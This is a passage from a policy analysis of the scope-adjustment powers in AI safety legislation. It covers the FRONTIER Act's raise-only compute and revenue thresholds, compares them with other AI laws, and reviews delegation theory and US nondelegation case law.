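The Under Secretary would have more freedom over duties than over coverage. The bill calls for minimum requirements for safety frameworks, reviewed every year and updated as the Under Secretary finds necessary or appropriate. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill can stay flexible as capabilities and practices change, partly because licensed organizations would judge each company's framework instead of the law fixing technical standards. That is a fair point about the largest developers' duties, but it does not help with a developer that the thresholds leave out.

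One of the bill's other rulemaking powers does affect scope, and the Under Secretary could use it to widen or narrow what is covered. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write criteria for a "substantial modification" to a frontier model. A developer would have to publish a new report when it releases a model with such a modification, so broader criteria would cover more releases by the same companies.

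The criteria might also affect which companies the law covers. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, the bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". Suppose a developer spends 9×10^25 operations on the original run and 2×10^25 on later work. The developer is covered only if the later work counts, which would bring the total to 1.1×10^26. The bill clearly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the dispute would be about other kinds of work. An Under Secretary who wanted to cover more models could try reading "other substantial modification" broadly, though a court might see that as a way around the limit on lowering the threshold.

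The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a single frontier model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Like designation, this power singles out one model, but it does not extend the law's scope. The Secretary could not use it against a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even one that posed the same danger.

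The Under Secretary, who would have the power to raise the thresholds, would have little independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions creates the office. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the position requires no Senate confirmation and has no fixed term or appropriation. A Secretary who wanted a higher threshold could probably get one proposed. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of AI, whose head would presumably need Senate confirmation.

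### What a raise-only power protects against, and what it cannot repair

The main protection is for developers below the thresholds. A university or start-up that trains models with 10^25 operations could plan on staying outside the law unless Congress changed it. The Under Secretary could not extend the law to such developers by rule, whether to enlarge the agency's role or to respond to an alarming news story. This fits the sponsors' stated aim. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "only the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI.

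The power could also be used to narrow a law that has become too broad. If many of the models that Epoch AI expects to pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030 turned out to be harmless, the Under Secretary could exempt their developers without waiting for Congress. Inflation will also make the revenue and spending thresholds stricter over time, and raising them is a routine correction that hardly needs a new statute.

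But the bill's standard is about risk, and a model does not become safe because newer models have overtaken it. With better algorithms, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 may be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount today, unless defenses improve too. An Under Secretary who applied the standard faithfully could not raise the threshold merely because 10^26 had become ordinary, and would need evidence that models just above 10^26 do not present catastrophic risk. The power may therefore be less useful than it first appears for keeping the law focused on the frontier.

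A power only to raise the threshold cannot extend coverage to dangerous models that fall below it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could only document the problem in the review held every two years. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes reversing the power so that the compute threshold can go down but not up. That would address the loss of coverage, but only Congress could then release developers that no longer need regulating. A power to move the threshold both ways would fit the bill's own standard better than either version, because the standard addresses covering too few models as well as too many.

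The same problem affects the financial tests. A research company could spend $12 billion on AI development over 36 months and earn $20 million in revenue. Its spending would be high enough for the top tier, but its revenue would be too low even for the middle one. It would have to report on its models and its incidents, but it would not need a published safety framework or an audit. The Under Secretary could raise the $50 million revenue requirement but not lower it, so only Congress could put this company in a higher tier.

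The Under Secretary also could not replace training compute with another measure, such as a benchmark test. The bill's review clause covers only the existing thresholds and, unlike SB 53, does not provide for recommendations on new definitions.

An Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds too far. A high enough compute threshold would leave no developers in any of the three tiers, because every tier depends on the definition of a frontier model. The main safeguards are the bill's standard and the comment process. State law might not fill the gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If courts applied that ban to developers below the federal threshold, each increase would release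 companies from federal duties while still preventing states from regulating them in those areas.

### Where the federal bills stand

None of these federal bills has become law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing in August 2026 for a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models, following a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

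On November 19, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline of a competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs is sponsoring it with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, which could adopt stronger protections. A state could set a lower compute threshold than the federal one, so a federal definition that missed some models would do less harm than under the FRONTIER Act.

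Jacobs also called the SAFE AI Act "built to adapt as the technology changes". The announcement does not specify who would adapt it, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. They have little time, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Who may change what

The table gives the position under each law or bill whose text addresses the question. "Either" means the threshold or definition can become broader or narrower.

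| Law or bill | Status | Who may change what | Direction | How often | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Department of Commerce: any technical condition | Either | As needed, on a regular basis | None, after consulting four other officials |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | The executive, by decree: the compute number and additional high-impact uses | Either for compute; additions to the statute's list of uses | At any time | Cabinet deliberation; no vote in the legislature |
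| California SB 53 | In force | Legislature: any definition, with advice from the Department of Technology | Either | Advice every year, first due by January 1, 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Legislature: the numbers; regulator: interpretation by rule | Either | At any time | Legislature and governor for the numbers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | General Assembly: the numbers | Either | At any time | General Assembly and governor |
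| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Government Operations Agency: compute numbers only | Either | Every year from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models |
| Canada's AI and Data Act, as introduced | Lapsed January 2025 | Cabinet: the criteria for a high-impact system | Either | At any time | No vote in Parliament |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Congress: the definition of an advanced system | Either | At any time | Both chambers and the President |
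| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Congress: any definition, with possible advice from the Center | Either | No fixed schedule for advice | Both chambers and the President |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Under Secretary of Commerce: compute, revenue and spending numbers | Up only, which narrows scope | Review at least every two years | None, after notice and comment |

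## What is the case for giving the regulator more of this power, and for giving it less?

American lawyers and political scientists argued about how much Congress should leave to agencies long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Their positions range from requiring the legislature to make every change to letting an administrator change any number in the law. Most AI bills fall in between, and their drafters have borrowed from both sides.

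### Keeping the decision in the legislature

David Schoenbrod made the best-known modern case against delegation in his 1993 book, *Power Without Responsibility*, and restated it in a reply to critics, *Delegation and Democracy* (1999). The Constitution requires majorities in both houses to pass a new law, and a fifth of the legislators can insist on a recorded vote. People therefore know who consented to the law on their behalf and can vote those members out. A member who votes to cut an AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP has to defend that vote to every developer it brings under the law.

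Delegation breaks that link because members can vote for safe AI and leave an agency to decide which companies will bear the cost. They take credit for the goal and blame the agency for the expense or for failing to deliver. They can also help constituents on both sides of a dispute with the agency, because this help leaves no public voting record.

Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. It mostly left the hard decisions to the Environmental Protection Agency, but it required carmakers to cut emissions of three pollutants from new cars by 90 percent. That was one of the few provisions members fought over. Schoenbrod concludes that a number in a bill forces legislators to take sides, because anyone can move to replace it with a higher or lower one. By this reasoning, setting the compute threshold is the power Congress should be least willing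 to delegate.

Schoenbrod became concerned about delegation because the EPA was years late in dealing with leaded gasoline, which endangered young children, so his argument is not for less regulation. He is convinced that Congress would have acted sooner if it had been unable to leave the problem to an agency. Nobody can test that, and the example of AI gives it little support. No federal agency has specific authority over frontier models, so Congress has had no agency to leave them to, yet it still has not passed a law on them.

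Peter Schuck of Yale replied in the same symposium that how much to delegate is itself a policy choice, which legislators and lobbyists fight over openly (*Delegation and Democracy*, 1999). California's SB 53 fits this description, since legislators removed the Attorney General's updating power after opponents objected. Schuck also thinks that a lawmaking system should provide public participation, deliberation and competence as well as responsibility. People can often participate more effectively at an agency, because they can't tell how a law will affect them until the agency makes a specific proposal.

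Schuck seems right that voters can hold legislators responsible for deciding to delegate. Holding them responsible for what the agency does afterwards is harder, and Schoenbrod points out that voters rarely get to choose between a candidate who delegates and one who does not. But legislators could still avoid blame if delegation ended. A sympathetic review of Schoenbrod's book in Reason notes that Congress also legislates through riders to spending bills, without voting on them separately.

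It is less clear how much any of this matters for a single threshold. *Deconstructing Nondelegation* (2010) traces the serious concerns to the cumulative effect of many broad delegations over time. On this view, a power to adjust one number would be a fairly small matter unless Congress also gave the same agency power over duties, licenses and uses. Schoenbrod (2020) also softens his earlier position, acknowledging that his previous work "minimized" Congress's need to delegate.

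### Letting the administration decide

Jerry Mashaw took the opposite side in *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985) and developed the argument in a 1997 book. He doubts that votes on exact wording tell the public much, because voters choose a member of Congress for a general outlook, such as pro-labor or pro-business, and no member controls the wording of a bill. The President is elected too, and broad statutes let an administration respond to what voters want. If the public elects a President who promised lighter AI rules, an agency with power over the threshold can raise it, whereas the President would have to persuade Congress to change a threshold set by statute.

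Supporters of delegation also appeal to expertise. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* argues that Congress has too few AI experts to write the necessary detail, and recommends an agency with explicit authority and some flexibility. Speed is another reason to delegate, but it is weaker than it sounds because agencies can take more than four years to finish a rule.

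Schoenbrod replies that an administration can be responsive without being responsible. The President does not have to sign an agency's rule, and can disown it. Voters judge a President on wars and the economy, so a President is unlikely to lose an election over one rule. A member of Congress is more exposed, because a local issue that moves 5 percent of voters to the challenger changes the margin by 10 points. This is a good argument about a factory rule in a factory town, but a vote about training compute would probably not decide the election in many districts.

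Mashaw's other argument is that majority voting can fail to produce a winner, while an administrator can pick an option. Suppose three legislators are choosing between compute, benchmark scores and company spending as the basis for a law. One ranks them in that order, the second prefers benchmarks, then spending, then compute, and the third prefers spending, then compute, then benchmarks. Compute beats benchmarks by two votes to one, benchmarks beat spending, and spending beats compute, so no option beats both of the others. Schoenbrod answers that views in Congress tend to line up on a scale from liberal to conservative, which makes such cycles unlikely. They are probably also unlikely in a choice between compute thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, where most people will prefer the numbers closest to their favorite. This is less obvious for a choice between measures, so Mashaw's argument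 is stronger for letting the regulator replace a measure than for letting it change a number.

### An administrator who could change any threshold

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, put a very broad version of this power into a model act, which it published in 2024 and revised in 2025. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the act a template for legislators and admits that it is "relatively ambitious". The act would let the head of a new agency "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in the act's definitions of terms such as high-compute developer, high-performance chip and major hardware cluster. The Center included this power because it thought definitions suited to today's methods might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five.

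The Administrator would have to use notice and comment, and the power's stated purpose is to keep protecting against major security risks as technology changes. These requirements formally put the power at step 5 of the scale of discretion, but the clause sets no highest or lowest number, so in practice it is close to step 6. The purpose also favors widening the law's scope, because an Administrator could more easily justify covering a model on security grounds than exempting one.

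*RTFB* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the 2024 version section by section. Developers would initially have had no duties for systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. At or above that level, a developer would have had to register its training plan and test the system every month. Systems of "high concern" would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. A developer who defied an emergency order could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years. With duties this heavy, a change in scope would matter far more to a company than it would under the FRONTIER Act, where companies in the lowest tier mainly have to file reports.

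Mowshowitz supports regular updates but is less sure that the agency's discretion should be so broad. The permit criteria include the applicant's reputation, which could let officials favor established companies or punish ones they dislike. He would put more guidance in the statute. He also notes that the act's yearly review covers only whether thresholds are adequate, when it should cover whether they are still necessary.

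The same review makes what may be the best argument for discretion. A determined developer can get around almost any fixed technical rule. If officials cannot consider whether a developer is acting in good faith, the rules have to be strict enough to stop the worst developer, and everyone else has to follow them too. Officials with some discretion could regulate the others more lightly. The argument depends on trustworthy officials, and the act tries to secure them. The Senate would confirm the agency's head, and senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. Mowshowitz worries that the three-year rule is too harsh, presumably because it would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

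### Discretion within limits

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, speaking for themselves and not for the Institute, defend a narrower power. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments to the group preparing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect legislators to leave it out unless someone champions it. They think three worries are obstacles to including it, and propose remedies for each.

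Companies worry that they cannot plan a year-long training run if the agency can change a threshold at any time. Arnold and Bernardo want the statute to set regular reviews, with fixed procedures and consistent timelines. They also want the agency to be able to act quickly between reviews when necessary, which would bring back some of the uncertainty. A statute could reduce that uncertainty by defining when such action is necessary.

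Legislators worry about overreach, such as an agency using a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. The remedy is a purpose clause that limits how the regulator can update its scope. One sample clause would allow the regulator to cover only models that are the most advanced to date in some domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a specified harm. Another would tell the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The first clause would let a regulator raise its threshold as the frontier advances and still cover a small model that had become dangerous. A regulator with the power only to raise the threshold could not cover that small model.

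The remaining worry is that a state agency may not know enough to make good updates. The remedy is to choose a competent body and give it data, money and access to outside experts.

Arnold and Bernardo add that moving the threshold is often a poor way to relieve a particular group. They suggest an exemption process that could release a developer who shows that months of use have not contributed to a specified risk. They would also let an agency narrow an exemption for open-source models, but only on stronger evidence than usual. The same idea would work for a threshold. A statute could let the regulator widen the law but require stronger evidence for widening it than for narrowing it.

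Critics of delegation doubt that limits on it will do much. Schoenbrod argues that detailed instructions to an agency only make it easier for legislators to hide their responsibility for the result. A numerical limit can also be too loose to matter. Regulation (2025), a Cato Institute magazine, describes a dispute on the Supreme Court over whether Congress must cap the amount when it delegates a power to tax. Justice Kagan argued that Congress could evade such a rule by choosing a very high cap, and Justice Gorsuch replied that legislators would take some of the blame for choosing it. Similarly, an AI law that allowed any threshold from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP would barely limit the regulator. People who favor broad delegation object that a legislature has to set the limits with the same poor information that led it to delegate.

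### A model of the trade-off

Political scientists have tried to explain how much legislatures delegate in practice. Postell (2023) thinks delegation is only partly explained by abdication by a Congress that lacks expertise or wants to shift blame, though much of the literature treats it as simply that. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress needs time and expertise to make policy itself, but loses control when it leaves policy to an agency. It delegates airline safety, which is technical and brings few votes, but writes tax law in detail because members value the power to grant tax breaks.

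Epstein and O'Halloran's theory predicts that Congress will delegate more when a subject is complex and less when the other party holds the White House. In the 257 important laws they collected from 1947 to 1992, on average 28 percent of a law's major provisions delegated authority to the executive. Of these laws, 79 percent set requirements for rulemaking, 55 percent required reports and half had time limits, which suggests that delegation within limits is the normal American practice. Epstein and O'Halloran warn that precise numbers in a statute don't necessarily prevent special favors. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 was full of such numbers, and the industries it protected largely supplied them.

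The economist Bengt Holmström gave this trade-off its standard mathematical form, notably in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A simple version works for the scope of an AI law. Let x be the breadth of the law, where 0 is the narrowest scope that could turn out to be right and 1 is the broadest. The best breadth, ω, depends on facts that the legislature does not have when it votes, such as how dangerous mid-sized models will become. Every value of ω between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The legislature's loss is (x − ω)², so large errors are much worse for it than small ones. The regulator learns ω before it decides, but prefers a breadth of ω + b, where b is its bias. If b is positive, the regulator always wants a broader law than the legislature does.

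If the legislature fixes the scope itself, its best choice is x = 1/2, and its expected loss is the average of (1/2 − ω)², which is 1/12. If it leaves the regulator free, the regulator always chooses ω + b, so the error is b and the loss is b².

The legislature could also let the regulator choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. When ω is below 1 − 2b, the regulator chooses ω + b, and the legislature's loss is b². For higher values of ω, the regulator chooses the cap, and these cases add (2/3)b³ to the expected loss. The total expected loss is (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³, or b² − (4/3)b³, for any b up to 1/2. The best cap is 1 − b because it is the midpoint of the range of ω in which the regulator chooses the cap.

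| Regulator's bias (b) | Loss if the legislature fixes x = 1/2 | Loss if the regulator is free | Loss if the regulator is free below a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A free regulator does better than a fixed statute until its bias, b, reaches about 0.29. A capped regulator does better than both until b reaches 0.5, where the cap falls to 1/2 and leaves the regulator nothing to decide. Delegation is worthwhile because the legislature is uncertain about ω. If it could narrow the possible values of ω to a range half as wide, its loss from fixing the scope would drop to 0.021, while its loss from a free regulator with a bias of 0.2 would still be 0.040.

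A cap can rule out a law that both the legislature and the regulator want. With a bias of 0.2 the cap is 0.8, which is too low for both of them if ω turns out to be 0.95. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the legislature should keep the cap anyway, because a regulator that could go higher would do so too often.

In an AI law, a cap on breadth is a minimum for the compute threshold, because a lower threshold covers more models. The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator only raise the threshold, which caps the law's breadth at its starting scope. In the model, such a cap seems to work only if the law starts out broad. Suppose the legislature starts from its best guess of 1/2, and a regulator with a bias of 0.2 can only narrow the law. The expected loss is 0.056, which is better than under a fixed statute but worse than with no limit on the regulator. The FRONTIER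 Act does not start out broad, because its initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP is the highest in any of the main AI laws.

### Regulators the model does not fit

The calculation assumes that the regulator wants too broad a scope. If the regulator wants one that is too narrow, b is negative and a cap on breadth does not help. The legislature then needs to set a minimum breadth by capping the compute threshold, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

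An agency that industry has captured may want the narrowest possible law whatever the facts are. If the legislature gives such an agency a range, the agency will always pick the narrow end, and its expertise is wasted. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that a principal can still benefit from the knowledge of agents whose preferences do not depend on the facts, by having them make a proposal that it accepts or rejects. That resembles step 3, in which the regulator proposes and the legislature must approve. But the legislature needs time to vote and enough knowledge to judge the proposal.

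Elections also change the regulator's bias. One administration may want to cover far more models than Congress intended, and the next may want to cover almost none. Laussel and Long (2019) consider a voter who writes a constitution without knowing what future politicians will want. They find that the best arrangement has both a floor and a cap, with a wider range between them when the state of the world is more uncertain. This supports putting both a lower and an upper limit on where the regulator can set an AI law's threshold. The limits need not depend on who is in office. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that a single cap for every type of agent is best if large errors are harmful enough compared with small ones.

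A regulator's bias could also depend on events, for example by growing after a serious accident. *Random Cap* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation, calls constant bias one of its more restrictive assumptions and notes that relaxing it may require both upper and lower limits.

For AI, the least safe assumption is probably that the regulator knows ω. If the regulator knows no more than the legislature and is free to choose, it will pick 1/2 + b. The legislature's expected loss is 1/12 + b², or 0.123 at a bias of 0.2, which is worse than writing the number into the statute. A cap of 0.8 would make no difference, because the regulator would choose 0.7. So Arnold and Bernardo's worry about capacity deserves at least as much attention as their worry about overreach.

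Ball and Gao (2024) examine how to get such an agent to investigate. One method is to remove the option it would choose if uninformed, along with those close to it. A regulator that had to choose between a clearly broad and a clearly narrow law would have more reason to find out which was right. Writing that restriction into an AI statute would be strange, though, and paying for the investigation is simpler.

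Consent also has no value in the model. With a bias of 0.2, moving from a fixed scope to a capped regulator reduces the legislature's expected loss by 0.054. Someone who thinks elected members should set the limits of the law might forgo that reduction to keep those limits subject to a vote. Schoenbrod would go further and deny that better results could make up for the missing consent, and changing the bias would not settle that disagreement.

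### When the right scope keeps changing

In Holmström's model, the parties choose once. Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel's *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014) studies fixed laws whose results change as the world does. In their theory, a legislature may want to delegate even to an agency that knows no more than legislators do. The agency can keep adjusting the policy, while a legislature that needs more than a simple majority may be unable to, because members who prefer the new results can block a correction.

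To illustrate with the same numbers, suppose the legislature knows the best scope exactly on the day it votes, but the best scope then moves by 0.05 a year. After t years the fixed law is wrong by 0.05t, and the loss is (0.05t)². A free regulator with a bias of 0.2 loses 0.04 every year. The fixed law is better for the first four years and worse after that. The regulator's total loss is lower if the law stands unamended for more than about seven years.

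One reason to let the regulator redraw the scope is that the legislature cannot amend the law every year, and cannot predict the change well enough to write a formula into the statute. Estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient differ so widely that a formula based on one of them could be badly wrong within two years.

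## What does the US Constitution let a legislature hand over?

Holmström's model puts no limit on how much a legislature can delegate, but the US Constitution does, at least in principle. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court reads it to bar Congress from passing that power on. The Court has used this rule, the nondelegation doctrine, to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In the leading recent decision, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court rejected another challenge by 6 votes to 3. An AI statute drafted with ordinary care should therefore survive. But the three dissenters want courts to enforce the doctrine more strictly, and some clauses that would look natural in an AI bill might not survive stricter enforcement.

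### A tariff the President could change by half

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President change the rate by up to 50 percent to equalize production costs between the United States and competing countries. President Coolidge raised it to six cents, and an importer objected. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the increase. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may grant such a power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the official has to follow.

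An AI law could copy this design closely. Congress might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and let an agency move it by up to half on finding certain facts. But that range would soon be too narrow, because if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by 50 percent in about three months. Even raising the threshold tenfold would keep up with that growth for only about 17 months.

In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two delegations of power, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned the President's power to ban the transport of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. Congress had given him no criterion for deciding whether or when to impose the ban. *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a power to approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond general aims such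 as expanding the economy. *Schechter* is more famous, but *Panama Refining* may be the more useful warning for AI legislation, because it shows that even a power over a single subject can be struck down if the statute gives no criterion for using it.

Since then, the Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. It reads such phrases in the context of the whole statute, so the surrounding provisions can give a vague clause more specific meaning.

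### More power requires more guidance

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Trucking companies and other businesses argued that this wording did not specify how much pollution was too much. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Scalia wrote that "requisite" meant neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and that this gave the agency enough guidance.

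Scalia also explained that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Congress need not tell an agency how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store, but it must give substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole national economy. The air standards required substantial guidance, and the Court still found one short phrase sufficient.

How much guidance a legislature must give a regulator for changing an AI threshold should therefore depend on what the law imposes on companies above it. A court should expect clearer instructions for changing the thresholds in the Center for AI Policy's model act, which includes permits and prison sentences, than for those in the FRONTIER Act.

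In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court also held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting its own limits on how it uses the power. The lower court had suggested that the EPA could rescue the statute this way. If a statute unlawfully gave an AI regulator unlimited discretion over its scope, the regulator could not fix the problem by announcing that it would cover only the most dangerous models.

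### Adding a drug to the list

The closest precedent for changing a regulator's scope is a drug case, *Touby v. United States* (1991). Federal law makes it a crime to manufacture drugs on certain lists, called schedules. Adding a drug permanently took 6 to 12 months, and chemists exploited the delay by altering a banned molecule slightly and selling the new version. In 1984, Congress let the Attorney General add a drug temporarily to Schedule I, the most restrictive list. The process had several steps:

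1. The Attorney General had to find that adding the drug was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".
2. The finding had to take account of the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health.
3. The drug also had to meet the usual criteria for Schedule I, including a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.
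4. The Attorney General had to publish a notice 30 days in advance, send it to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and consider any comments from the Secretary.
5. The listing expired after a year, with a possible extension of six months if proceedings to make it permanent had begun.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a stimulant known as Euphoria while it was temporarily listed as a controlled substance. They argued that Congress must give more than an intelligible principle when it lets an official decide what is a crime. Justice O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court, left that question open because the statute placed several specific limits on the Attorney General and would pass even a stricter test. Defendants could also challenge the listing at trial, although the statute barred earlier court challenges.

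Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The regulator would have to find an imminent hazard and consult another department, and its order would expire unless a full rulemaking followed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could not cover such a model, because they apply only to models above the Act's threshold.

The analogy is imperfect because the Attorney General could usually point to people who were already abusing the drug. An AI regulator would often want to act before anyone had misused a model, when its evidence might be test results and predictions. *Touby* does not establish that a court would accept such evidence as readily, though the phrase "imminent hazard" does refer to future harm.

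### *Gundy* and the stricter test

*Gundy v. United States* (2019) was also about whom a law covered. A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register, and left the Attorney General to specify how the requirement applied to the more than 500,000 people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of those people, was convicted of failing to register and argued that Congress had handed the Attorney General the decision whether to cover him.

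The Court upheld the conviction by 5 votes to 3, with Justice Kavanaugh not taking part, but there was no majority opinion. Justice Kagan, writing for four Justices, read the statute to require registration of all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, a reading that left the Attorney General with discretion over little more than timing. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wanted to.

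Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented. He thought Congress could delegate in only three ways: it could settle the policy and let the executive "fill up the details", write a rule that applies when the executive finds certain facts, or assign tasks that already belong partly to the executive, as many in foreign affairs do. In his view, the power to decide whether half a million people had to register fit none of these categories.

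Gorsuch did not reject *Touby*, however. He suggested that the Court had upheld the drug statute because it gave the Attorney General an essentially fact-finding job. His test could allow a regulator to change its scope, provided Congress had chosen which facts matter and what follows from them.

### A program that has to evolve

After *Gundy*, four Justices seemed ready to revive the nondelegation doctrine, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That 2025 case gave the Court a chance to do so. In 1996, Congress required telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it did not set the amount. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected costs by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own revenue. At the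 early 2022 rate of 25.2 percent, a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, challenged the scheme together with a carrier and several consumers, arguing that the payments were taxes and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Justice Kagan, now writing for a majority, applied the ordinary test, under which Congress must make clear the "general policy" an agency has to pursue and the "boundaries" of its authority. The statute calls for "sufficient" contributions, which she read as a ceiling as well as a floor. She wrote that a friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive.

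The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine the program as it saw fit. Kagan answered in the opinion that a program fixed at a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could still fund only essential, affordable and widely used services for the groups Congress had named. An AI statute could similarly require a regulator to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date, as long as the statute itself set the criteria for inclusion.

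Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, replied that the majority had invented those limits. The statute requires the FCC only to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and the FCC had long maintained that a service need not meet every criterion. In 1996, the agency was debating whether to subsidize touch-tone phones, and it has since paid for broadband and announced support for Wi-Fi on school buses. The contribution rate rose from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025, although Gorsuch acknowledged that part of the rise came from shrinking phone revenue.

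The two sides also disagreed about how much the program had grown. Kagan compared 1999 with 2024 and found that carriers' payments had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion, adjusted for inflation. Gorsuch started from 1998, when some of the programs were just beginning, and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan's starting year seems fairer for judging how the FCC used its discretion once the programs were running. Neither figure shows whether the statute or the FCC's own restraint limited the program's growth.

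The majority's reading of "consider" could surprise people who draft AI laws. Gorsuch asked whether every instruction to consider something had now become a mandate. Bills that let a regulator change its scope often list factors to consider, as the FRONTIER Act does. A court that wants to uphold a loose delegation might treat such a list as binding conditions, which would leave the regulator with less discretion than Congress intended.

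### Kavanaugh's concurrence and later decisions

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote separately to defend the intelligible principle test. Some of his worries about broad delegation had eased because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes and now demand clear authority for major rules. He also thought the nondelegation doctrine should have an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. The President's power to reset the export threshold for supercomputers fits easily there. A requirement that an American company report on a model it sells at home fits less easily, even if Congress calls it a security measure. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, worries more about this kind of power, arguing that broad delegations over emergencies and national security invite abuse, though he rejects Gorsuch's remedy.

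Kavanaugh's other concern was independent agencies, whose heads the President could not remove at will. He suggested either ending that protection or applying a stricter test to the agencies' powers, perhaps by making them submit rules to Congress for approval. The Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, according to Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. The ruling removes much of the reason for a stricter test, but it also means that Congress probably could not create an AI commission whose members the President cannot fire. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that agencies Congress meant to be independent are now illegal altogether. Congress could avoid that problem in a new AI agency by letting the President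 remove its head at will.

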